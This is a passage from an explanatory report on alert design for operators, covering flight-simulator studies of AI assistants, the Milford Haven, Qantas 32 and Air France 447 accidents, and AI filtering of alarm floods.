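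Das and colleagues point out that the planner changed the selection, timing and wording of alerts together, so the experiment can't show that shorter wording caused the improvement. Much of the improvement may have come from selection. Across the 20 scenes, the planner gave 49 messages, only modestly more than the baseline's 40, but far more of its messages were about problems the briefing had left out. An assistant that skipped the briefed problems and described the rest in full might have done nearly as well.

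The planner also had an exact record of what each participant had been told. On a ship, the software would have to estimate whether the engineer had read the handover note and still remembered it. If that estimate was wrong, the engineer could receive the alert "engine hot" without knowing which engine it referred to.

### Two assistants in a flight simulator

A general voice assistant built on a language model can explain almost anything, but usually only when asked. *A Pilot Study*, a 2025 workshop paper by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared such an assistant with one that gave short warnings unprompted.

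They randomly assigned each of 23 pilots to one of the two assistants. Eleven had Claude 3 Opus, a general language model from Anthropic, which could draw on aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information. These pilots could type or speak their questions. The other 12 had LISA, which compared the state of the aircraft with past accident reports and gave brief spoken and written prompts, such as a reminder to set the flaps before take-off.

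Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulator from a mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. The aircraft was a fully loaded Beech G36, a small propeller plane, and the temperature was 39°C. Hot, thin air reduces lift and engine power, so the plane could barely climb.

In the first scenario, the engine was partly failing. It turned at 2,500 revolutions a minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700, and the only safe choice was to abandon the take-off. All 11 pilots with the general model took off and crashed, while about 80 per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident. The general model could have answered questions about engine speed, but a pilot had to notice the low reading before thinking to ask.

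In the second scenario the engine worked, and the pilots had two attempts to choose the safer runway, keep the flaps up and climb to 14,500 feet. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36 per cent of the 11 with the general model. Nine of those 11 had stopped using the model, which Arnold and colleagues put down to frustration and lost trust. Many pilots had disliked its long answers.

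The two pilots who used the model asked it about the flaps, and it gave them the wrong setting. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but this one, in these conditions, did not. The answer matched what the pilots already suspected. The aircraft performed worse, and they lost control and crashed. At least five others in the group crashed without consulting the model, so bad advice explains only some of the accidents.

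The gap between the groups is wide enough that it probably isn't due to chance, even with so few pilots, but its cause is much less clear. LISA gave warnings unprompted, used fewer words and drew on reports of accidents like the ones the researchers had recreated, and any of these could have made the difference. No group flew without an assistant, and none had a general model that gave short, unprompted warnings. The study also did not measure how many needless warnings LISA would give on ordinary flights, or what pilots would do when LISA was wrong.

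The two crashes show that a plausible wrong answer from the general model can contribute to an accident, but not how often it would. Two wrong answers out of two are compatible with an error rate anywhere between 16 and 100 per cent. Claude 3 Opus also dates from 2024. A newer model might well give the right answer about the flaps, but it would still be little help to a pilot who didn't know there was anything to ask.

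### What an explanation can add

An explanation can help the operator start diagnosing the problem. It may also help them judge when to follow the system and when to overrule it, which researchers call calibrated trust.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from one task, in which students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Software recommends one, but it sometimes overlooks or miscalculates a factor such as rain. With a fuller explanation, students also see graphs of how the software scored each vehicle, so they can check its reasoning against the map. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments by their research group and found that fuller explanations made decisions faster and more accurate, lowered students' reported workload, and raised their trust.

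Students' accuracy improved because they accepted good advice more often. They were no better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general. This helps when the software is usually right, but it does not amount to calibrated trust.

The recommendation itself may contribute to the problem. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the vehicle task with and without a recommendation. The recommendation made their choices faster and more accurate but made them worse at noticing errors in the system's information. Showing only the supporting information encouraged closer scrutiny but did not significantly improve their choices.

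Explaining a system's advice has helped people more than telling them how confident the system is. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that explanations helped people use the advice and confidence information did not. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence figures. Their 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions, and half saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. Those who saw the figures followed 75 per cent of the advice to turn and the others followed 72 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The confidence figures only ranged from 65 to 80 per cent, so they may have been too similar to be useful.

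An explanation before the task worked better. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that the aid took the navigation rules into account. The rules favour a right turn, so students had tended to reject correct advice to turn left. These 72 students followed it 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study. The researchers had also changed how the aid calculated its advice, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Still, operators don't have to spend time in an emergency reading what they already learned in training.

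### Explanations under time pressure

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for the vehicle task. People given 12 seconds used the automation's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Fuller explanations improved accuracy but did not offset the effects of the shorter time limit.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, explanations did not help people identify a hostile ship while they were also keeping track of its past moves. One possible reason given in the paper is that reading an explanation uses the same working memory as the task. According to research cited in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which covers emergency medical services, people also rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have had little time to look at the case first. Having enough time to think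 after seeing the suggestion makes them less likely to accept it blindly.

A hurried operator may feel reassured simply because an explanation is there. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the software's advice with a calculator, at a small financial penalty. Those with fuller explanations checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Annotations also did not help nurses when predictions were wrong.

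The effect of explanations on workload varies by task. In the pooled vehicle experiments, fuller explanations lowered it. But people supervising an autonomous ship in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reported more workload when the system explained its proposed manoeuvres by comparing them with alternatives. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), median workload was between 66 and 73 in the simpler scenarios and about 85 when events on several drones needed explaining at once. Some of that increase must have come from the events themselves.

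A likely reason for the disagreement is that some explanations reduce the operator's work and others add to it. The graphs in the vehicle task showed the results of sums that students would otherwise have done in their heads, whereas a list of alternative manoeuvres gives a supervisor more to consider.

The form of an explanation matters too. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared several forms for computer security analysts. Plain-language explanations led to the fastest decisions, but novices tended to trust them too much. Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the system's verdict, improved accuracy but took longer and produced the highest workload. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* tested 22 clinicians diagnosing lung disease and found that decision trees caused the least mental load and flowcharts the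 most. No format had a detectable effect on accuracy, though only a large effect would be detectable in such a small group.

Nearly all these workload figures are people's own ratings, which can miss part of the effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used reaction times instead, since people with less spare mental capacity respond more slowly. Participants were slower when they had AI help reading computer code, and the effect lasted into a quiz they took without the AI.

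Showing a reading in context can explain an alert with hardly any words. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give the example of a marathon runner whose slow resting heart rate keeps setting off a hospital alarm. If the display includes the patient's normal rate, a nurse can see at once that the alarm limit is wrong for this person. The paper recommends numbers and icons for simple, predictable situations and graphs for complex, uncertain ones. On the ship, a small graph of the engine's temperature could replace the 18-word sentence about how it has risen, but it wouldn't help an engineer who is away from the screen.

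### Fluent explanations of faulty readings

A language model that explains an alert often works from the same readings as the system that raised it, so a faulty sensor can make both wrong. Suppose an engine's temperature sensor drifts upwards while the engine stays cool. The alarm sounds, and the model uses the rising readings to produce a clear, logical but false account of failing cooling. Similarly, an explanation based on the relief valve's indicator light at Three Mile Island would have wrongly described the valve as shut.

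*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) describes a test using software that tracked demand on the German electricity grid and adjusted generation. For ten steps in a row, the software received readings that were 600 megawatts off. At each step, three language models each wrote a one-sentence explanation of the software's action. None of the 30 explanations questioned the readings, and one presented the false figure as an ordinary rise in demand.

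The models were unlikely to notice the error because they saw one step at a time and were told to explain the action, with no instruction to check the data. The error was also only about 1 per cent of total demand, and Raval and colleagues did not test whether a simple statistical check would have caught it. The experiment therefore leaves open whether language models can spot a bad sensor when given the right data and instructions, but designers should not assume that they will do so unprompted.

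In the vehicle task, the students had a chance of catching the software's errors because the map showed the rain that the graph had left out. When a reading is wrong, the operator needs a second source. For the engine, the message could include an independent measurement, as in "Engine 2 hot. Cooling-water flow normal." That would take about as long to hear as the short message, and it suggests either a different fault or a bad sensor. A simple rule could compare the two measurements without a language model.

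The extra sensor costs money, needs maintenance, and can itself fail. When the two measurements disagree, the engineer also has to work out which one to believe.

### Action first, reason first or reason on request

The engineer would know what to do within three seconds if the long engine message began with the action, but would have to listen for about 15 seconds if it began with the reason. A 15-second wait hardly matters when there are 14 minutes to open a valve, but a pilot has to start responding to a collision warning within five seconds.

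When the system may be wrong, telling operators what to do is riskier than describing the problem. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots encountered icing during 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, another had a display that described the icing condition, and a third had a display that told them how to respond. Either display helped when it was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was greater with instructions. The paper suggests that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it may be better to describe the situation and leave the action to the pilot, who then needs time and training to choose it.

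A third option is to keep the message short and give the reason only if the operator asks. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* compared two voice agents in partly automated cars. One told drivers what was happening and why in a single message, and the other first said what was happening and gave the reason on request. Of 30 participants, 18 preferred the full message and 12 preferred the short one. Participants felt they had to work harder with the short version, though some found the extra information in the full one distracting. Designers face the same choice with takeover requests, when the operator often has only seconds to respond.

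In two of the vehicle experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let students decide when to see the fuller explanation. The students opened it on 41 per cent of missions, even though it appeared immediately and did not clutter the display. In the first experiment, they opened it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more money. The choice did not make their decisions more accurate. About one in six students in the first experiment and nearly one in four in the second never opened the explanation.

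When operators see an explanation only if they ask for it, those who need one may not realise it. A senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Junior staff may also be less able to tell when an alert is odd enough to question.

| Order | Where it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action first | There are only seconds to respond, or the same action suits every likely cause | The operator may carry out a wrong instruction |
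| Reason first | The right action depends on the cause, or the system is often wrong | The operator starts later and has to choose the action |
| Reason on request | The alert is familiar and the operator can look into it later | The operator may never ask |

A designer could have the engine alarm speak the short message while the screen shows the temperature graph and the cooling-water flow, with the suggested cause one click away. An engineer who went straight to the valve after the alarm would act quickly but would miss a normal flow reading that pointed to a faulty sensor.

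## Managing dozens of alerts from one fault

Clear messages help an engineer deal with a single alarm, but a serious fault may set off dozens within minutes, even if the company has reviewed its alarms carefully and set sensible thresholds. The system then has to sort the alarms, combine them or hold some back, and any of these can hide the one that matters most.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

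On a Sunday morning, a severe electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude oil distillation unit, and during the morning every unit in the cracking plant shut down except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The operators tried to keep the cracker running.

The explosion came about five hours after the trouble began. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traced it to a process vessel's outlet valve, which was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system to the flare, which burns off waste gas. A drum on the way to the flare catches stray liquid, but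 far more arrived than the system could handle. The drum's outlet pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited about 110 metres away. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

According to exida, a process safety consultancy, the operators received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. A single operator would have needed 46 minutes to acknowledge and read them all at ten seconds each. One of the alarms warned of a high liquid level in the flare system, and the operators missed it.

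Prioritizing the alarms better would have helped, but only partly. If 5 per cent of the alarms had been high priority, as the standards recommend, the operators would still have had about 14 high-priority alarms, or one every 47 seconds.

HSE also found that the control room's graphics gave no proper overview of the process. An overview that compared the flow into each vessel with the flow out might have shown that liquid was collecting, even though the valve's position was displayed wrongly. Other causes were unrelated to alarms. The refinery had maintained its equipment badly and modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and the operators kept the unit running when they should have shut it down.

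### Twenty alarms from one cracked pipe

Suppose a crack opens in the pipe that carries cooling seawater to a ship's engine. The engine, number 2, drives one of the two generators in use. Water sprays into the engine room and collects in the bilge, the lowest part of the hull. The engine overheats and shuts down. The other generator, number 3, cannot carry the whole load, so the power system cuts power to equipment classed as non-essential. In this invented example, nobody has reviewed the ship's alarms, and the crack sets off 20 of them.

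| What happens | Alarms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe cracks | Cooling-water pressure low; cooling-water flow low (two sensors); bilge level high | 4 |
| Engine 2 overheats | Water temperature high; oil temperature high; engine 2 shut down | 3 |
| Engine 2 stops | Oil pressure low; fuel pressure low; speed low; generator 2 voltage low; generator 2 frequency low; generator 2 disconnected | 6 |
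| Power runs short | Generator 3 overloaded; non-essential supplies cut; two engine-room fans, air conditioning, galley and laundry stopped | 7 |

Of these, the engineer most needs to see the bilge alarm, which means that the engine room is flooding, and the overload on generator 3, which means that the ship may soon lose all power.

**Ordering by priority.** Most alarm lists are chronological. The consultancy exida points out that during a flood, alarms scroll off the page faster than anyone can read them. It recommends keeping the most serious alarms together at the top, and cites industry research in which operators performed best with this arrangement. They then neglect low-priority alarms, which is the right choice if the priorities are correct. On the ship, the bilge and overload alarms go to the top, with the 18 others below them. But sorting by priority loses the sequence, so the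 low-pressure alarm that came first ends up somewhere in the middle. A separate timeline can preserve the sequence by showing the alarms in slices of, say, 30 seconds next to the operators' actions.

**Showing the first alarm.** Once an engine has stopped, nearly all its alarms are active and look equally important, so a "first-out" display marks the one that came first. In this case, it marks low cooling-water pressure, which points the engineer towards the pipe. If the pressure sensor is slow, the display might mark a later effect instead.

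With **suppression by operating state**, the alarm system can check whether an engine is running before it raises a low oil pressure alarm, because low pressure is serious in a running engine but normal in a stopped one. After engine 2 shuts down, the alarm system withholds the six alarms that any stopped engine and generator would cause. After the power system deliberately cuts off supplies, the alarm system also withholds the five alarms from equipment that has lost power, leaving nine alarms.

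Airliners use the phase of flight in the same way, and hold back less urgent alerts during take-off and landing. This method can hide a real problem if the system registers the wrong state. If a faulty signal shows engine 2 as stopped while it is running, the engineer will get no warning that its oil pressure has dropped. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, similar logic silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalled.

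Suppressing alarms can also be unwise even when the system has identified the state correctly. The engine-room fans supply air to engine 3, which is now carrying the whole electrical load. Withholding their alarms for five minutes is reasonable, but after half an hour engine 3 may overheat as well. A suppression rule therefore needs an expiry time as well as a condition.

**Shelving by the operator.** An operator can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a fixed period. After the suppression rules have left nine alarms, the engineer might shelve the second flow alarm, which adds nothing to the first, and the high oil temperature alarm, which will clear only when the engine cools, leaving seven. Shelving lets operators use knowledge that no rule covers, such as knowing that a sensor is broken. But if it takes ten seconds per alarm, shelving 11 of them would take almost two minutes of the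 emergency, so it suits nuisance alarms that the operator can deal with before a flood. Each shelved alarm should return automatically, and the next shift should be able to see the list. Otherwise an alarm can stay off indefinitely, like the gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon.

**Grouping by cause** uses a map of which equipment depends on which to replace several alarms with one line that the operator can open. Twelve of the alarms become "engine 2 cooling failure" and six become "non-essential supplies cut". The bilge and the overload each have their own line, so the engineer sees four lines.

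The bilge alarm has the same cause as the cooling failure, so a program that groups alarms only by cause would list them on the same line. An engineer who saw only a cooling failure might start the standby pump, which would push more seawater through the crack. Alarms should share a line only if the same response deals with all of them.

An overview display can show the number of active alarms in each area on a diagram of the ship, such as 12 on engine 2, seven in power distribution and one in the bilge. The engineer can then open the list for one area. The display should colour each area by its most serious alarm, because the single bilge alarm signals the greatest danger.

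| Technique | What the engineer sees first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 alarms in order of arrival | Important ones scroll away |
| Priority order | 20 alarms, with 2 at the top | The sequence is lost |
| First alarm marked | 20 alarms, with 1 marked | The first alarm is not always closest to the cause |
| State suppression | 9 alarms | The recorded state may be wrong |
| State suppression and shelving | 7 alarms | The operator may forget a shelved alarm |
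| Grouping by cause | 4 lines | A wrong label may lead to a wrong response |
| Overview | 3 areas | The detail is one step away |

A ship could combine several of these methods, for example by putting the four grouped lines in priority order beside the overview. All of them depend on engineers having anticipated at least roughly how the equipment would fail.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of an Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments tore through the left wing and belly and damaged about 650 wires, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *QantasA380 Accident Report*. The three remaining engines went into backup modes, and fuel leaked from the wing.

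The A380's warning system, ECAM, arranges its messages by priority and shows the crew a procedure for each. Captain Richard de Crespigny told Shorrock (2019) that on flight QF32, ECAM queued 40 checklists in the first second and about 60 more over the next few minutes. The crew worked through roughly 100 in the air and 20 on the ground. De Crespigny said a pilot in a simulator might do four.

The ordering showed the crew where to start and helped them share the work. The first officer went through the checklists one at a time while the captain flew. They learned they would have to lower the landing gear by gravity and should brake only once the nose wheel was on the ground. The crew had told air traffic control that handling the messages would take about 30 minutes, but it took about 50.

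Even the first few ECAM messages were awkward to handle. The first was an overheat warning for an engine whose turbine had already burst. The crew had to reduce thrust and watch the engine for 30 seconds. During that time, a higher-priority fire warning interrupted the procedure for about two seconds. When it vanished, ECAM returned to the overheat warning and restarted the procedure, including the 30-second wait.

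Some later checklists were wrong because, for many of the aircraft's sensors, a cut wire looked the same as a reading of zero. De Crespigny calls this garbage in, garbage out in QF32.aero's *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015). ECAM also handled each failure mostly in isolation. The aircraft had lost much of its roll control, its fuel was out of balance, and it was about 41 tonnes over its maximum landing weight, but no checklist showed whether it would stay under control when it slowed to land.

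De Crespigny waited 20 to 30 seconds, until the aircraft was flying steadily, before turning to the checklists. The crew then discussed each one before acting on it. Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2012) reports that they stopped every ten minutes to decide whether to carry on with the checklists or land. They did not follow messages to move fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact.

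The captain, de Crespigny, eventually lost track of the failures. He then stopped asking what had broken and started asking what still worked, which he calls inverting the logic. To land, the crew needed enough fuel, working flight controls, wheels and brakes. They had at least two and a half hours of fuel for each running engine. Before landing, de Crespigny also tested how the aircraft handled at low speed with the flaps and landing gear down, a check that no airline or Airbus manual called for at the time. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

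A display could support that approach by listing what still works next to what has failed. On the ship, it might show that generator 3 is running, the steering has power and engine 1 is available to start.

The crew guarded against wrong checklists mainly by never acting on a single indication, as de Crespigny explains in QF32.aero's *QF32 Book* (2012). This did not always work. ECAM displayed instructions to shut down one of the two hydraulic systems, and the system's fluid gauge was falling, so two indications agreed. Investigators later found that the system had lost no fluid, so both indications probably came from the same damaged wiring. As the system lost pressure, two more ailerons and five more spoilers (wing panels that help the aircraft roll and slow down) stopped working.

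Among the many alerts, the pilots also missed a call from the cabin. The cabin crew had seen fuel escaping from the left wing and used the emergency call, which sounds a horn in the cockpit. The pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. They learned of the leak after the second officer went into the cabin, where a passenger pointed it out on the view from the tail camera. The ATSB concluded that the confusion had not made the flight unsafe, but had delayed potentially important information. The emergency call should have a sound that no other alert uses, because the caller may have seen the damage directly.

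Alert suppression played a smaller part. One set of wheels under the left wing had no working brakes, but ECAM's flight-phase logic withheld the alert. The crew already knew that their braking was reduced, so the missing alert may have made little difference. After landing, a speed signal was still frozen above 50 knots, so the electrical system continued to operate as though the aircraft were flying, and most of the cockpit screens went blank when the crew shut down the engines.

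The pilots had advantages that many operators lack. There were five of them in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because two extra captains were on board for a training check, and the crew had almost two hours before landing. De Crespigny says that any Qantas crew would have done as well, but a pilot alone with ten minutes of fuel could not have worked through 100 checklists.

### The Brookhaven simulator study

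Accidents show how badly a flood of alarms can go, but not which technique would have helped. To find out, researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and the Halden Reactor Project in Norway compared several techniques in a full nuclear plant simulator. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their results in 2000 in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*.

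Six two-person crews of professional operators took part. The researchers varied three features of the alarm system:

- *Display.* Alarms appeared on fixed tiles, on tiles combined with a message list, or within the diagrams of the plant itself.
- *Processing.* The system showed every alarm, removed nuisance alarms, or removed redundant ones as well.
- *Availability.* The system either hid the less important alarms until the operator asked for them or moved them to a separate low-priority screen.

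They combined these into eight designs, and every crew used each design once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one. Removing nuisance alarms cut the number of alarms by about half, and removing both nuisance and redundant alarms cut it by about three-quarters. For comparison, state suppression removed 55 per cent of the alarms in the ship example.

The reductions had only modest effects on the plant, the operators' tasks, their situation awareness and their workload, and most of those effects depended on how complex the scenario was. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively.

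The operators' opinions differed much more. They clearly preferred the greatest reduction, because it made important alarms easier to find and understand. They also preferred hidden alarms to a separate low-priority screen, which seldom held anything useful and which they feared somebody might read by mistake. But they did not want the system to delete anything, because they wanted to be able to open the hidden alarms to confirm what had happened or check whether another alarm was valid. They liked fixed tiles because each alarm appeared in the same place, although new alarms became hard to spot when many tiles were lit.

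The researchers concluded that poor scenarios or measurements had not hidden real differences between the designs. They thought that the designs were all fairly good, that the simulator provided plenty of other information, and that the operators changed where they looked to make up for whatever a design lacked. However, with only six crews, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

That explanation helps reconcile the study with Milford Haven. When the alarm list was crowded, the Brookhaven operators could turn to other displays that were accurate. At the refinery, the graphics gave no overview and one valve's displayed position was wrong, so the operators had much less to fall back on. The study also deliberately excluded bad designs, so it offers little evidence of what a plant would gain by fixing a bad alarm system. It does suggest that a plant with a decent one may gain more from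 better process displays than from hiding another quarter of its alarms.

The study is weaker evidence that hiding alarms is safe. Across 16 scenarios, the operators identified no important information that the processing had removed, but a sample that small is still compatible with a loss in as many as one scenario in six.

### Filtering, grouping and summarising with AI

Engineers usually write suppression and grouping rules by hand, one piece of equipment at a time. An AI system can learn some of these rules from past records. If engine 2 has shut down 50 times, and generator 2's low-voltage alarm followed within ten seconds on 49 of them, the system can learn to group the two alerts.

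A model can filter alarms by estimating from earlier responses how likely the operator is to need each one, and withholding those below a threshold. A language model can then summarise the rest: "Engine 2 shut down after losing cooling water. Generator 3 is overloaded." If the filter has withheld an alarm about water in the bilge, this summary would be accurate but incomplete.

A model trained on operators' past responses will also learn their bad habits. A filter trained on the *Viking Sky*'s brief, repeated low-oil alarms could easily have classified the next one as noise.

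Rare faults are harder still, because the records may contain no examples of them. According to Flight Safety Australia, the disc failure on Qantas flight 32 was the first of its kind in 200 million hours of operation for that engine family. A model trained on earlier flights might have recognised individual messages, but its training data would not have included that combination.

The case for filtering is strongest where people already leave most alerts unread. Conklin and colleagues cite a Vectra AI survey in which computer security teams received 4,484 alerts a day, about 760 of them true, and could not deal with 67 per cent of the total. A team that randomly chose which alerts to read would miss about 510 true ones a day.

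Suppose an AI filter hides 90 per cent of the false alerts and 1 per cent of the true ones (both rates are invented).

| | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown each day | 4,484 | 1,127 |
| Alerts the team can handle | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| True alerts that nobody reads | about 510 | about 8 |

On these figures the filter is clearly worth having, even though it hides real attacks. But the comparison overstates its benefit. Analysts do not choose at random, so they would miss fewer than 510 without it. An attacker can also learn what the filter hides and stay below its threshold, so the eight hidden alerts could include the day's most skilful intrusions.

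A filter that scores each alert separately can also miss attacks that unfold slowly. Conklin and colleagues describe an attack that shows up as a slow series of medium-severity alerts in different parts of a network. Each alert might fall below the threshold, even though the series as a whole is alarming. Grouping alerts first and then deciding which groups to show is safer, but it adds a delay because the system has to wait for enough of the series to arrive.

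Little evidence exists so far on how well such tools work in practice. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues as the only one to follow security analysts working with language models over time in a live operations centre. The analysts used the models to make sense of events and gather context, but seldom to reach a final verdict. Singh and colleagues suggested that the tools present evidence instead of recommendations. For the ship, that would mean showing the engineer the falling water pressure and the rising bilge level side by side, without a label such as "cooling failure".

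Researchers are still working out how to tell when a process plant operator needs help. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had no support, the second had filtered alarms, the third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI decision aid. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling failure caused an alarm flood, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was expected to need to fix the failure.

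Amazu and colleagues used the simulator's logs to look for early signs that a participant would respond wrongly. The logs recorded how quickly participants reacted, how many plant diagrams and procedures they opened, and how they silenced and acknowledged alarms. Some of these measures helped predict wrong responses. A real control system already stores much of this information, so a plant could use it to adjust a filter without fitting operators with sensors. But students who see three scenarios may behave differently from operators with 20 years on the same plant, and an expert who opens few diagrams may already know the answer.

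### Keeping withheld alarms within reach

The most basic safeguard is a visible count of the alerts the system has withheld, with a list that opens in one step. The Brookhaven operators wanted such a list. Conklin and colleagues propose a similar view for their submarine. It would show how many alerts the AI had handled, suppressed as noise or passed to the technician.

However, operators soon stop noticing a bare number. On the ship, "11 withheld" looks the same whether or not the fan alarms are among the 11. It helps to divide the count by area and reason, as in "Engine 2 stopped: 6. Supplies cut: 5", and to mark any alarm that would have been serious in another state.

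The filter should always let some alarms through, including those for fire, flooding, toxic gas and failure of the alarm system itself. The list of exempt alarms has to stay short. Each department has a reason to want its own alarms on it, and if half the plant's alarms are exempt, the filter will do little to reduce the number an operator sees when one fault sets off dozens.

Before using an AI filter, a plant can test it on records of past alarm floods and check where it would have shown the alarm that mattered. Because those records cover only past faults, engineers can also simulate floods from combinations of faults that have never occurred together. After installation, somebody should regularly check a random sample of the alarms the filter withheld. If reviewers check 100 and find none that mattered, up to about 3 per cent of the rest could still be important. To rule out an error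 rate of one in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 and find none that mattered. Staff should do these reviews in quiet periods, and they need enough time for them.

The filter will also fail at some point, possibly during the same emergency. When it stops, it may hide every alarm, giving the operator no sign that anything is wrong, or release them all at once. One compromise is to keep the hand-written rules running underneath, so that if the filter failed, the engineer on the ship would go from four lines to nine alarms rather than 20. Someone then has to maintain both systems and retest them together whenever the equipment changes.

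## Handing control back to a person

Some automated systems warn the operator before they stop working. Others stop first and then raise an alarm, so the operator has to take control while still finding out what has failed. This happened on 1 June 2009, when the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic.

### Air France flight 447

The flight was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders. At about 2:02 a.m. the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots took over.

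At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls switched to a backup mode that did not prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). The co-pilot on the right took the controls and pulled the nose up.

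At that moment the crew had lost little more than their speed readings, and the left-hand reading was correct again after 29 seconds. Neither pilot called for the procedure, which was to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and hold the nose angle and engine thrust given in a table.

The messages on the screen didn't help the crew. Several computers had detected that the measured speeds were wrong, but each reported only the consequences for itself: autopilot off, automatic thrust off, protections lost. No message identified the speed readings as the cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks may have made the crew fear flying too fast. The co-pilot on the left read some of the messages aloud, in no clear order, while the aircraft climbed steeply.

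Both pilots had practised handling a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier. Some Air France pilots said that the exercise had produced no warning messages, because every speed sensor gave the same wrong value. The real failure therefore looked quite different from the one they had trained for.

The climb set off another alert, a musical chord that sounds when an aircraft leaves its selected altitude. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the main stall warning. One of the pilots eventually pressed a lit amber button, which cancelled a different alert. The button for the chord was beside it, but unlit. BEA thinks the pilot may have been trying to stop the noise.

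At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began repeating "Stall", along with a sound like a cricket. The warning continued for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. To recover, they needed to lower the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls kept raising it. When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled.

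### An alarm that punished the right action

The A330's computers reject angle-of-attack readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. Without those readings, there is no stall warning. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but in this stall the nose was so high relative to the airflow that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots.

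When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he then raised the nose, and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have learned to raise the nose when he needed to lower it.

Nobody knows whether the co-pilot drew that conclusion. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without a correct response, so its later silence can't explain why the aircraft stalled. BEA thinks recovery was probably impossible by the time the captain returned, though the intermittent warning made it harder for him to understand the situation. The same logic may have done more harm in the first seconds after the disconnection, when it cut short a stall warning that should have lasted several seconds. Such a brief warning is easy to dismiss as false.

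A designer could keep the warning sounding until valid readings show that the stall is over, but if the sensors never recovered, it would continue after the aircraft was safe. The display could instead show "stall warning unavailable" so that the crew would not take silence to mean the stall was over, but that adds another message to a crowded screen. BEA asked the European regulator to review how the warning works at very low speeds and to consider a dedicated alert for when the computers detect a failure like this one.

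The alerts were only one of several causes. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The shock of the disconnection disrupted their teamwork, and the captain had left without clearly naming a deputy. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, disappeared and came back several times, and it was indicating a slight climb when the main stall warning began. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes, but had not recognised that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure for it.

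### How long a driver needs

In driving, the equivalent of the autopilot's disconnection alarm is the takeover request, also called a request to intervene or a transition demand. Sato's *Human Factors Research on the Transition from Automated to Manual driving* treats these terms as equivalent. The driver's duties depend on the level of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must take over on request.

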